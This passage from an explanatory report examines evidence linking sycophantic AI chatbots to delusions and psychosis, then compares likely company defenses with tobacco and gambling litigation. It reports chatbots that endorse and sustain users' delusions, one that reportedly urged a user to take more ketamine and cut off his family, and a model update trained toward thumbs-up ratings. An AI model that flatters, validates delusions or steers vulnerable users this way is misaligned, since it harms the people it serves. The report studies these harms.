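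Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ran an experiment closer to the mechanism in the simulation. They asked 557 people to work out a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them the next set.

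Only 5.9 per cent of the people who used the normal chatbot found the rule, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points. When the chatbot gave random sets of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found it and confidence fell by 56.8 points. Batista and Griffiths also told some chatbots to confirm each guess, for instance by offering 8, 10, 12 to someone who thought the numbers had to go up by two. The results were statistically equivalent to those of the normal chatbot.

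A set like 8, 10, 12 is true evidence because it fits the rule. It misleads people only because the sets that would have proved their guess wrong are left out, much like the selective facts in Chandra and colleagues' simulation. But the task took about five minutes and nothing depended on the answer. People with strong beliefs about their own lives may be harder to sway. More participants in the random-numbers group also left before giving a final confidence rating, so the comparison of confidence is less certain than the comparison of discoveries.

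### Who influenced whom in real conversations

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, so the best evidence on real delusional spirals comes from chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs (2026)* describes the logs of 19 people, with about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. About half of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient.

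Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used these logs to test the companies' view that the chatbot merely echoes a user who would have become deluded anyway. They had a language model label each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, then compared two statistical models. One allowed both the user's and the chatbot's earlier messages to affect what the user wrote next, while the other allowed only the user's own. The model that included the chatbot's influence fitted the logs much better.

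The user's delusional messages had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but half of that effect wore off in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer, and after about two turns it was the larger one. On average, the strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written. If a company argues that users often started the delusional exchanges, a family can reply that the chatbot kept them going.

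These results show the order of events but don't prove a cause. A chatbot may respond to early hints of a delusion that a yes-or-no label misses. Its reply would then predict the user's next delusional message without having caused it. The labels also contain errors. All 19 people had given their logs to a study of chatbot harm, so the data leaves out people who argued with a chatbot for an evening and then forgot about it.

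### When the illness came first

Doctors have described patients whose illness clearly came before heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports on a 19-year-old man who believed that online media was sending him coded messages about a mission. He began spending most evenings alone with an AI only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment. His chatbot use can't explain why he fell ill, though it might have affected his recovery.

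Other cases have several possible causes. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They attribute the episode mainly to drugs and treat the chatbot as one of several interacting factors. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, reports on a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with a fever, a fast heartbeat, confusion and total insomnia, so her doctors also had to look for a physical illness.

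The largest clinical study here supports both sides. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Twenty-five of them had a history of psychiatric medication, and 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital. The researchers judged that a chatbot had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

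A company could cite those three cases to argue that chatbots rarely make healthy people psychotic. But Bergson and colleagues put 18 of the 28 cases in a category they call "amplifier", where the chatbot worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. If they are right, vulnerability and validation both contributed to most of the cases. Their evidence is limited because they had clinicians' notes but no chat logs. An earlier history also didn't clearly separate these patients from the 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots harmlessly, although the groups may be too small to show a real difference.

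People may also use chatbots more because they are becoming ill. Buck and Maheux surveyed about a thousand Americans aged 18 to 25 and screened them for early signs of psychosis (*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, 2026). Those at elevated risk were no more likely than those at low risk to have tried AI, but among people who had tried it, 22 per cent of the elevated-risk group used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of the low-risk group. The elevated-risk users were also about twice as likely to regard a chatbot as a therapist (46 per cent against 22 per cent).

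Because Buck and Maheux surveyed each person only once, they can't tell whether risk led to heavy use, heavy use raised the risk, or something else, such as loneliness, caused both. If risk led to heavy use, that would explain why ill people so often have long chat histories. The chatbots could still cause harm, because the people most at risk would be getting the most validation.

### People with no earlier illness

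Some reported cases are hard to blame on a known illness. Torres had no history of mental illness when he began using a chatbot for office work. Chandra and colleagues recount that within weeks he came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and that he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. Ketamine can affect the mind by itself, but if the chatbot told him to take more, the drug may be part of how the chatbot harmed him.

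Bergson and colleagues' results also make it harder to attribute the harm entirely to a pre-existing illness. Although most of their 28 patients had received psychiatric treatment before, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with only 3 of the 17 patients who used chatbots without harm. This suggests that chatbots may be especially risky when a psychotic illness is just beginning, and people at that stage may not yet know they have an illness to disclose.

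A user's lack of psychiatric history is weaker evidence against a company than it seems, because everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, usually without a chatbot involved. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that many of the publicised cases resemble a brief kind of psychosis that comes on suddenly, often with no obvious trigger, and clears up within weeks. Psychosis also tends to begin in the late teens and twenties, when people are especially likely to use AI, so some first episodes will follow heavy chatbot use by coincidence.

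If companies assume that everyone who becomes psychotic had a hidden predisposition, no case could count against their claim that predisposition was to blame. To make the claim testable, they would need evidence of vulnerability other than the breakdown itself, such as family history or symptoms from before the person used the chatbot.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Nielsen and Osler object to the terms "AI psychosis" and "AI-induced psychosis" because people apply them to illnesses that may need different treatments, and sometimes to odd beliefs or romantic attachments that aren't illnesses. They point out that delusions about technology predate AI. In 1810, a doctor described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was controlling him. Nielsen and Osler also worry that the label will shame people into hiding their chatbot use from family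 and doctors.

Their objection to the word "induced" matters most for questions of blame. They compare the term to "job loss psychosis", which would treat one event as the explanation for a whole illness. They argue that if chatbots could make healthy people psychotic, there should be many more cases, given how many people use them.

That argument is evidence against a large effect on healthy people, but a small effect could easily go unnoticed. In the invented table, a validating model triples the risk for users who are not vulnerable, yet 99,997 out of 100,000 of them still come to no harm. The comparison with job loss also supports the families' case more than it first appears to. Although "job loss psychosis" would be a poor diagnosis, both job loss and a chatbot can contribute to a breakdown.

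Au Yeung and colleagues find a label more useful. They prefer "AI-associated psychosis", which does not assert a cause, and argue that recognising it could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and help regulators count cases. They also think these cases involve something new. A chatbot can help a user build a delusion, whereas the machine in Matthews's delusion never answered him. The cases reported so far mostly involve delusions, with few of the hallucinations or disorganised thoughts common in other psychotic illnesses. But journalists selected many of those cases, and a delusion such as being chosen by an AI makes a better story than incoherent speech.

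Nielsen and Osler agree that conversations with chatbots deserve study and that a provocative name can pressure companies. The dispute is over what to call these episodes and whether they form a separate illness. A court or a designer can ask whether a particular model made a particular person's condition worse without settling either question.

### What prevalence figures can show

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate is more than a year old and predates several generations of ChatGPT. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company has validated its figures, and that the figures can't be used to distinguish ordinary psychosis from delusions associated with AI.

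In a newer study, Bergson and colleagues counted 28 diagnosed patients over more than three years whose notes linked their worsening to a chatbot. These patients made up 0.013 per cent of those receiving mental health care at Vanderbilt. OpenAI's estimate measures something different, possible signs in a week of conversations among all its users, though Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges with" it. Their count would have missed patients whose doctors never asked about AI and people who never sought treatment.

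Buck and Maheux offer another measure, based on young people's self-reports. Among chatbot users at elevated risk of psychosis, 17 per cent agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them, compared with 3 per cent of those at low risk. Such answers need careful interpretation, because many people who are not ill believe the statement that drew the most agreement in both groups, that AI systems are an attempt by powerful people to control the world.

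These figures can't be used to tell how much of the illness chatbots caused, since they may include people who would have been ill anyway. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots harmed them, had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote, but it had no comparison group. In the invented example, there are 19.5 cases a year even among users of the non-validating model, and each of those users would have a chat history that a journalist or lawyer could read.

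To separate the model's contribution from the users', researchers would have to compare similar people who used different models over the same period. AI companies are well placed to do this because they often release a new version to some users before others. If signs of psychosis became less common among users who happened to get a less validating version first, their vulnerability could not explain the difference. Researchers would still need medical follow-up to check that these users were healthier, since some might have stopped telling the chatbot what they believed.

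## How tobacco companies argued that smokers knew the risk

From the 1950s to the mid-1990s, American cigarette companies won almost every lawsuit that smokers or their families brought against them. They relied heavily on the argument that smokers had been warned and chose to keep smoking. Daynard and Gottlieb, in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim*, point out that this conflicted with the companies' other main defence, that cigarettes had not caused the illness. The two defences still worked well together in court, because if doctors convinced the jury that smoking had caused the cancer, the company could argue that the smoker had known the risk.

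Daynard and Gottlieb advocated suing tobacco companies when they wrote this in 1999. They later co-wrote the two main studies of the industry's rhetoric discussed below. Their view of the companies' motives is partisan, but much of their evidence comes from court records and the companies' own documents.

### From denying harm to defending choice

In January 1954, five cigarette companies placed an advertisement in 448 newspapers that questioned research linking smoking to cancer. *Food industry messaging pulled from Big Tobacco playbook* (Mejia, 2014) describes a study of news coverage, legislative testimony and industry documents from the 1950s and 1960s. The study found that the industry mainly used the news to raise doubts about whether cigarettes were harmful, and that appeals to personal responsibility were absent.

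TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Institute* reports that the industry's lobbying group made a film in 1972 suggesting that tense, aggressive, outgoing people were more likely both to smoke and to get heart disease. If so, personality might explain the disease, and cigarettes might be harmless.

*The origins of personal responsibility rhetoric in news coverage* (Mejia, Dorfman and colleagues, 2014) analysed news coverage from 1966 to 1991 to find out when tobacco companies began to stress personal responsibility. Industry representatives began using the argument regularly in 1977, and by the mid-1980s it dominated what they said in public. At first they mostly defended smoking as a personal freedom that regulators should leave alone. In the 1980s, as smokers and their families sued, the companies described smoking as an informed choice and held smokers responsible for the consequences. News coverage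 is an imperfect record of this change, since reporters decide which statements to print.

The idea of informed choice also had support outside the tobacco industry. Bailey explains in a history of tobacco policy that, after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking, the government wanted smokers to make informed decisions and assumed that they would then quit. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason makes a principled case for leaving the decision to smokers. It argues that people choose to smoke, unlike catching cholera, and that a government entitled to discourage every risky decision would have no clear place to stop.

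That is an argument against restricting smoking, and it doesn't settle who should pay when a seller has misled its customers. Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, found that the industry used "freedom of choice" in public relations to mean liberty and the right to smoke, and in court to mean that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the courtroom argument influenced the public one. The companies rarely used the words "personal responsibility" in either setting.

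### How warnings came to protect the seller

Tobacco companies drew on the legal ideas of assumption of risk, which concerns what an individual smoker knew and chose, and "common knowledge," which concerns what everybody knows. An influential summary of American law published in 1965 stated that "good tobacco" was not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking might be harmful. Some states went further, including California, where a 1987 law prevented individual smokers from suing until the state amended it in 1997.

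According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992), federal law required every cigarette packet sold in the United States from January 1966 to carry a health warning, and barred anyone from requiring any other statement about smoking and health on the packet. The companies argued that this also protected them from lawsuits over inadequate warnings, because a jury that awarded damages for a weak warning would in effect be requiring a stronger one.

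A federal appeals court accepted much of this argument in 1986. Time's *Butting Out a Lawsuit* reported that the ruling might affect almost 100 other cases. Appeals courts in Boston and Atlanta soon ruled for the companies too, according to Time's *Caveat Fumator*. Judges reasoned that Congress had balanced informing the public against protecting the national economy, and that awarding damages would upset that balance.

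The warning therefore blocked claims that the companies should have told smokers more, and it gave the companies evidence that anyone who kept smoking had known the danger.

### The case of Rose Cipollone

Rose Cipollone began smoking as a teenager in 1942 and smoked one to two packs a day for most of her life. The Third Circuit's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1990) describes what she knew and believed. She started with Liggett's Chesterfields because she wanted to look like the film stars in the advertisements, and she took the word "mild" to mean safe. A 1952 advertisement told readers to "play safe" and cited a medical specialist who had found no harm to smokers' noses and throats. In 1955 she switched to Liggett's L&M, which the company advertised as "just what the doctor ordered".

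There was also strong evidence that she had heard about the danger. From 1947 her husband, Antonio, repeatedly told her that smoking was bad for her, and he later showed her news reports about cancer. When she developed a bad cough, she prayed to a saint not to get cancer. But she testified that she had not believed smoking would give her lung cancer, that perhaps she hadn't wanted to believe it, and that she thought tobacco companies "wouldn't do anything that was really going to kill you".

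Doctors found lung cancer in 1981 and told her to stop smoking, but she couldn't. After surgeons removed a lung the following year, she still smoked occasionally in secret. She described herself as addicted. She quit in 1983, when she was terminally ill, and died in October 1984.

The couple had sued Liggett, Philip Morris and Lorillard in 1983, and Antonio continued the case after Rose's death. Before the trial, industry lawyers tested their arguments on mock juries. Risi and Proctor, in *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth*, quote the lawyers' conclusion that a defence verdict was more likely if jurors concentrated on the smoker's choices and history: "the well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff." The mock jurors rated Rose and her family as the worst witnesses for their own side and the best for the companies. Antonio had warned Rose out of concern for her,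 but his warnings showed that she had been told of the risk.

During the four-month trial, the judge ruled that the evidence would allow jurors to find that the companies had conspired to hide and misrepresent the dangers of smoking, as the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Allows Tobacco Firms’ Trial to Continue* reported. In June 1988 the jury rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy, but found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, that this failure had helped cause Rose's smoking, and that her smoking had helped cause her death. It also found that she had "voluntarily and unreasonably" faced a known danger, and assigned 80 per cent of the responsibility to her and 20 per cent to Liggett. Because her share was above 50 per cent, she recovered nothing on that claim under New Jersey's rule.

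The jury also decided that Liggett's advertising had amounted to a promise about health, and that Liggett had broken it. It awarded Antonio $400,000 for the broken promise but gave his wife's estate nothing. Darnell and Nadler write in *Important Rulings Emanating from the Cipollone Tobacco Trial* that no plaintiff had previously won money from a tobacco company.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned both results in 1990. Its 1986 ruling had limited the jury to judging Liggett for what it did before 1966, but the jury had judged Rose for smoking into the 1980s, and nobody could tell how much of her 80 per cent came from those later years. The court ordered a new trial in which only her earlier smoking could count towards the 50 per cent limit, although her later smoking could still reduce the damages. It also held that Liggett must have a chance to prove that she had disbelieved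 its advertisements. The judges noted that if she had known the dangers of smoking, she could not have believed the advertisements enough for them to count as a promise.

In 1992 the Supreme Court narrowed the protection the warnings gave. It ruled that the 1965 law did not block suits for damages, and that a stricter 1969 law blocked some claims about warnings and fraud but not others. It also allowed claims based on broken promises or conspiracy. By then Antonio had died too, and his son had taken over the case. According to *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, the family dropped it that November, so they never collected the $400,000.

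### Blaming smokers without mentioning responsibility

Risi and Proctor studied how lawyers made the same argument a generation later. They collected 318 closing speeches, about 21 million words, from 159 Florida trials between 2008 and 2016, and compared the two sides' vocabulary using two measures. The first is the share of a word's uses that came from the smokers' lawyers, adjusted for the length of the speeches. The second is the chance that a randomly chosen speech for a smoker used the word more often than a randomly chosen speech for a company.

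By the second measure, there was a 96 per cent chance that the smoker's lawyer said "they", usually meaning the companies, more often than the company's lawyer did. Company lawyers consistently used "he" and "she" more, because they talked about what the smoker had heard, decided and failed to do. This let them blame the smoker without mentioning personal responsibility. Smokers' lawyers accounted for 94 per cent of the uses of "customer", a word that reminds jurors that somebody sold the cigarettes.

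The phrase "free choice" appeared 450 times in speeches for smokers and only 32 times in speeches for the companies. The smokers' lawyers had taken over the phrase to ask how an addict's choice could be free. Company lawyers accepted that nicotine was addictive in general but disputed whether the particular smoker had been addicted. They argued that a smoker who had quit had never been addicted, and that one who hadn't quit had not tried hard enough.

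Husbands, sisters and children now testified that the smoker must have known the risk, a role historians had often filled in earlier trials. One company lawyer blamed a man for continuing to smoke "in the face of begging and encouragement from his children and from his wife".

Risi and Proctor sometimes overstate their results. They write that company lawyers never say "killed", although by their own measure about 15 per cent of the word's uses came from the defence. Florida law required these smokers to prove that they were addicted, so any competent defence lawyer would have talked about the individual smoker. Proctor has testified for smokers, including in some of the trials he analysed. He and Risi did not test whether any of this language won verdicts.

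### What weakened the argument

In 1994, smokers' lawyers began to obtain internal documents showing that the companies had known nicotine was addictive while telling Congress and the public that it wasn't. Daynard and Gottlieb quote a 1963 Brown & Williamson document that described the company's business as selling "an addictive drug". A 1978 memo from the same company stated that "very few consumers are aware of the effects of nicotine", which contradicts the common-knowledge defence. A 1980 industry document reported lawyers' worry that "we can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted'".

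The documents also showed that people could know smoking is unhealthy without knowing how dangerous or addictive it is. Daynard and Gottlieb cite a survey of more than 3,000 adults in which only 40 per cent of smokers thought their own risk of cancer was above average.

Two trials in 1996 suggest that documents showing concealment influenced jurors. Jurors in Florida saw such documents and awarded Grady Carter $750,000, although he had testified, "I am responsible. I bought Lucky Strikes." The jury in *Rogers v. American Tobacco* did not see the same documents and found that the smoker had assumed the risk. The cases differed in other ways, so the documents may not fully explain the different verdicts. Carter's award survived years of appeals, and the company paid him in 2001, according to case summaries published by the US health department.

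In Carter's case and several later ones, the companies chose not to ask for damages to be reduced by the smoker's share of the blame, known as comparative fault. Daynard and Gottlieb think the companies hoped that jurors who blamed the smoker even a little would award nothing. This strategy failed in Oregon in 1999, when a jury awarded $79.5 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, over the death of Jesse Williams.

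State governments avoided most of the argument about choice by suing over the money they had spent treating sick smokers. The companies could not argue that a state had chosen to smoke despite knowing the risk. The states' deception claims against OpenAI have a similar advantage. In the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, the main tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years, restrict their marketing and make internal documents public. Minnesota, which settled separately, had already forced the release of about 35 million pages. Because these cases settled, no jury decided whether the companies or the smokers were responsible for the costs.

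In 2006, after a long trial, the federal government won a judgment against the major tobacco companies under a law against racketeering. Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine, and she ordered them to publish corrections. Croyle and Bloch record in *An Important Moment in Tobacco Control* that the corrections began to appear in newspapers only in November 2017 and that a court order resolved the case in December 2022.

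Individual smokers still have to answer for their own conduct. *Engle*, a suit on behalf of Florida smokers, led to a $145 billion verdict in 2000. Florida's Supreme Court threw out the award in 2006 and ruled that smokers must sue one by one, though they could rely on some of the first jury's findings against the companies. Risi and Proctor put the number of possible claims at 800,000, but only about 250 had reached court by 2019. In one of those cases, a jury awarded a widow about $10 million in compensation and $80 million in punitive damages but put 49 per cent of the fault on her husband. *Another Punitive Damages Award in Florida Tobacco Litigation* (Horvitz & Levy, 2010) reports that the judge reduced the total to $46.3 million.

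Many smokers share the jurors' instinct. In *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, a study based on group discussions, one man said he couldn't blame the companies because "I still have the ultimate choice". Another told a fellow smoker that she never had the chance to choose responsibly because she didn't know what she was smoking.

### How far the comparison applies to AI assistants

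Altman's promise to "treat adult users like adults" resembles the tobacco companies' public argument about liberty, and OpenAI's defense that Adam Raine broke its rules resembles the argument those companies made in court. The resemblance proves little by itself, because an innocent company would also defend its customers' freedom and point out their mistakes. Evidence that the tobacco companies had hidden what they knew turned juries against them.

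Nothing comparable has yet emerged about AI companies. OpenAI has published an account of the failed GPT-4o update and estimates of how many users are in crisis, though it reportedly overruled staff who had objected to the model's language before the update. If internal records show that the company knew of serious harm and kept quiet, it will have a much harder time arguing that users made an informed choice.

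Dependence on a chatbot is harder to compare with dependence on cigarettes. Cigarette companies controlled the dose of nicotine, a drug that acts on the brain and causes physical withdrawal symptoms when people stop taking it, while a chatbot contains no drug. A company could still train a model to give replies that keep people coming back, as the states accuse OpenAI of doing, but a family would have to show that this weakened the user's ability to stop. The tobacco lawyers' argument that millions of people had managed to quit would be more persuasive about an app than it was about cigarettes.

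AI companies have a weaker claim than tobacco companies did that users knew the risk. Rose Cipollone's husband warned her about cancer for decades, but users who read that a chatbot can make mistakes don't learn that it might strengthen a delusion. Publicity could make the claim stronger. Tobacco companies hired historians to testify that news coverage had made the dangers of smoking obvious to everyone, and AI companies could one day use newspaper stories about chatbots and psychosis in the same way. If Congress required a standard warning on chatbots, companies might also argue that the requirement shielded them from further legal claims, so the wording of the law would matter.

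Chat logs will make these trials different from the tobacco ones. Rose could not remember which Chesterfield advertisements she had seen, and the courts argued for years over whether she had believed them. A chatbot's replies to a user are usually on record, and so are the user's own messages, which give a defence lawyer far more material for blaming the user.

The scientific evidence against cigarettes was also much stronger than the evidence against chatbots. The Surgeon General's 1964 report estimated that the average male smoker was nine to ten times as likely as a non-smoker to develop lung cancer, and decades of further research confirmed the link. No one has a similar figure for chatbots and psychosis. The 1972 film's theory that a certain kind of person both smokes and falls ill turned out to be wrong, but a similar theory about chatbots remains plausible because people at risk of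 psychosis may use them more.

Assistants are also useful to many people in ways that cigarettes are not, which strengthens a company's case under the risk-benefit test. But families suing over chatbots can point to models that respond more safely to the same messages and remain useful, so the benefits of assistants in general do not justify a design that validates delusions. In Rose Cipollone's case, by contrast, the judge dismissed her husband's design claim because he hadn't shown that a safer cigarette would have saved her.

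## How gambling companies confined harm to problem gamblers

Most people who gamble come to no serious harm, so gambling companies can admit that some customers become addicted and still treat addiction as a medical problem that affects a few people. Cigarette makers largely lacked this argument. It is the most developed form of the small-minority claim. Researchers have developed a theory to support it, and it has succeeded in court. Two gamblers, Graham Calvert and Harry Kakavas, lost cases that are now the strongest precedents for the user-responsibility argument.

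### The Reno Model

Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer set out the theory, known as the Reno Model, in *A science-based framework for responsible gambling* (2004). They wanted gambling companies, health services, community groups and governments to work together to reduce harm. They assumed that people can gamble safely, that many enjoy it, and that the final decision to gamble belongs to the individual. Under the model, companies should give customers the facts they need to choose, and the minority who lose control should get extra help. *Extending the RENO Model* (Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues, 2016) applied the same principles to treating patients.

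A limit strict enough to protect an addicted gambler would also restrict many people who bet a few pounds a week and enjoy it. The American Institute for Boys and Men is critical of the industry, but its *Sensible sports betting* (2026) warns that a ban could push bettors towards more dangerous, unregulated sites. Under the model, companies also must not mislead customers about the odds, because a customer who has been misled hasn't made an informed choice.

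Hancock and Smith (2017) argue in *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)* that the Reno Model made individuals responsible for harm and gave governments an excuse for weak regulation. They also accuse the industry of shaping gambling research to avoid regulation. The researchers who developed the model have disclosed industry funding for some of their work, which is a reason to check their findings but doesn't make them wrong.

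Other critics object that the model leaves out how companies recruit and keep gamblers. *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, an analysis of a British safer-gambling campaign, describes concerns that self-exclusion, spending limits and awareness campaigns deflect attention from these practices. The American Institute for Boys and Men adds that customers rarely use these tools and that the tools address harm only after it occurs.

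Blaszczynski, Ladouceur and Shaffer reply that critics have misread what they meant by responsibility. Their model leaves governments with final responsibility for consumer protection laws, and they regard it as one tactic within public health rather than an alternative to it. That is a fair defence of what they wrote, but a government can adopt the part about informed choice and neglect the part about regulation. A company that thinks of harm as a trait of certain customers also has little reason to ask whether a different game would have addicted fewer of them.

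### How much money comes from people with gambling problems

In a 2024 study for Connecticut's mental health department, the consultancy Gemini Research reported that 1.8 per cent of the state's residents, about 50,000 people, had a gambling problem. According to *Half Of Sports Betting Industry Revenue Comes From Addicts*, this group provided 12.4 per cent of lottery revenue, 21.5 per cent of all legal gambling revenue and 51 per cent of sports-betting revenue. Another 4.9 per cent of residents were at risk of a problem. Vixio reports that the two groups together, fewer than 7 per cent of residents, provided nearly 71 per cent of all legal gambling revenue.

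The comparison between 1.8 and 51 per cent is less extreme than it looks, because only about 10 per cent of residents bet on sports or play online games, according to CT Mirror. If that group included every problem gambler, problem gamblers would make up 18 per cent of it, which is still a minority but not a tiny one.

People are also bad at remembering what they spend. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, cite a test in which 514 customers of an Australian betting site estimated how much they had won or lost over the past 30 days. Only 4.1 per cent came within 10 per cent of the true figure. Estimates of revenue shares based on surveys are therefore rough.

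Forrest and McHale avoided this problem by analysing the records of 139,152 British online accounts at seven companies for the year to June 2019. They ranked customers by how much they had staked:

| Customers, ranked by amount staked | Share of the companies' net revenue (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | 37.4 |
| Top 5 per cent | 66.9 |
| Top 20 per cent | 89.2 |
| Bottom 50 per cent | 0.5 |

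Everyone in the top 1 per cent had staked more than £70,000 in the year. Forrest and McHale estimated that someone who staked £70,000 would typically lose a few thousand pounds, when the median British household had £29,400 a year to spend.

Account records show exactly what people lost but not who had a gambling problem, and some heavy spenders are just rich. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a review of the evidence, describes a Finnish survey that compared heavy spenders with people who had a gambling problem. People with a gambling problem were 2.8 per cent of the sample and accounted for 18.8 per cent of spending. Nearly half of them were among the heaviest spenders, but only 29 per cent of the heaviest spenders had a problem, so a company can fairly object when critics treat every heavy spender as an addict.

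Research also contradicts the claim that harm is confined to a few people. *Gamblers’ perceptions of responsibility for gambling harm* cites research from the Australian state of Victoria in which 70 per cent of the harms that gamblers reported fell on people outside the high-risk and problem categories. These people probably suffered less on average, but there are many more of them. In addition, 6.1 per cent of Victorian adults said that somebody else's gambling had harmed them. Informing the gambler, however fully, would not have given these adults a choice.

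Researchers also disagree about whether the minority is a fixed size. New England Public Media (2024) reports that the Connecticut researchers took the state's fairly low rate of problem gambling as a sign that populations adapt to legal gambling over time. But *New study finds uptick in problematic gambling* (Brown, 2025) reports that disordered gambling rose in Maryland after the state legalised online sports betting. If the number of addicted people depends on what companies are allowed to sell, addiction can't be entirely a trait those people already had.

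### How a rare harm can be central to a business

Suppose a betting company has 100,000 customers. Two thousand of them have a gambling problem and lose £5,000 each a year, a total of £10 million. The other 98,000 lose £100 each, or £9.8 million. The company can truthfully state that 98 per cent of its customers do not have a gambling problem, while it earns just over half its revenue from the other 2 per cent. If it helped those people to halve their losses, it would give up a quarter of its revenue. To replace all the revenue from problem gamblers, it would have to find another 100,000 ordinary customers.

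A small minority of customers can therefore strongly influence what a company wants from its product. The number of people harmed helps us judge how dangerous the product is, but the company's motive depends on how much of its income those people provide.

AI assistants may make money differently. Under a flat monthly fee, a subscriber who chats all night pays the same as one who logs on twice a week but costs the company more in computing. A company that sells advertising or charges by use would have more to gain from the all-night chats. Heavy users could also shape the product without paying more. OpenAI's failed GPT-4o update rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings. If a small group of dependent users had given a large share of those ratings, the model would have learned disproportionately from them.

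To find out, researchers would need to know what share of all messages, hours, revenue and ratings comes from users who show signs of delusion, crisis or dependence, and how those shares change when a company releases a less validating model. They can't learn this from OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress each week, just as they can't learn who pays for sports betting from the 1.8 per cent figure.

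### Games that encourage people to continue

Critics of the Reno Model want regulators to look at the games as well as the gamblers. Their clearest examples come from slot machines, including the speed of play. Forrest and McHale note that rapid online slots can involve dozens of separate bets in a minute, which leaves little time to reconsider after a loss.

Another feature is the near miss, a loss that resembles a win, such as two jackpot symbols with the third just above the line. Results are random, so a near miss doesn't help predict the next spin. In brain-imaging experiments, near misses activated some of the same regions as wins and made people more eager to keep playing, but studies of whether they make people play longer have had mixed results.

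The evidence is better for losses disguised as wins. A player who stakes £1 across twenty lines and gets 30p back has lost 70p, but the machine flashes and plays music as it would for a win. In experiments, players' bodies reacted to these losses much as they did to real wins, and players later overestimated how often they had won. The nearest equivalent in an assistant is praise for a bad idea, which also makes the user feel successful when things are going wrong.

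These features reach every player, and a designer can change them without identifying anyone as an addict. In October 2021, Britain's Gambling Commission required each spin of an online slot to last at least 2.5 seconds and banned winning sounds and images when players get back no more than they staked.

Offers aimed at heavy users are different because the company selects who receives them. Gambling firms have given their biggest customers bonuses, free bets, hospitality and personal managers. Rewarding heavy users is ordinary in other industries, as with airlines and their frequent flyers. But a betting company that rewards people for losing heavily will inevitably reward some who can't stop, as Kakavas's case shows.

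### Calvert, who would have lost the money elsewhere

Graham Calvert was a successful greyhound trainer who had won about £50,000 a year from betting. By May 2006 he was a pathological gambler. He had already closed accounts with other bookmakers, and on 5 June he asked William Hill to bar him from telephone betting for six months. Olswang's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* recounts that a team leader assured him he didn't need to do anything more, but did not set up the bar. Calvert kept betting and lost about £2 million, including more than £347,000 on a bet that the United States would win golf's Ryder Cup. William Hill had also mishandled an earlier self-exclusion, but he finished that period £7,000 ahead and made no claim for it.

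Calvert sued for negligence. In March 2008 the High Court in London held that William Hill's policy on problem gambling had not created a duty to problem gamblers in general. The company did owe a duty to Calvert, because he had asked for help and its employee had agreed to provide it. Calvert had requested the bar himself, which defeated the objection, often raised by companies, that stepping in would infringe a gambler's autonomy. The judge, Mr Justice Briggs, also found that betting by telephone made it easier to lose control, since callers hand over no cash.

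William Hill had therefore breached a duty of care, but it still won because Briggs found that Calvert would have placed large bets elsewhere and ruined himself anyway, if more slowly. He thought it would be a "travesty of justice" to make one bookmaker pay for a ruin its competitors would have caused. The Court of Appeal agreed that December. According to the Inner Temple Library's *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008), the court held that the company had undertaken to stop him placing telephone bets with it, not to stop him gambling altogether.

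An AI company could argue likewise that a deluded user would have taken the same beliefs to another chatbot. The strength of that argument depends on how similar the alternatives are. Any large bookmaker would have accepted Calvert's bets on much the same terms, but assistants differ far more in how readily they endorse a delusion. The reasoning in Calvert's case supports the user's family if his likely second choice would have contradicted him, but it supports the company if he would have kept looking until he found an assistant that agreed.

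Under this reasoning, the worse a company's competitors behave, the harder it is for an injured customer to win a case against it. If every bookmaker ignored requests for self-exclusion, each could cite the others' conduct in its defense.

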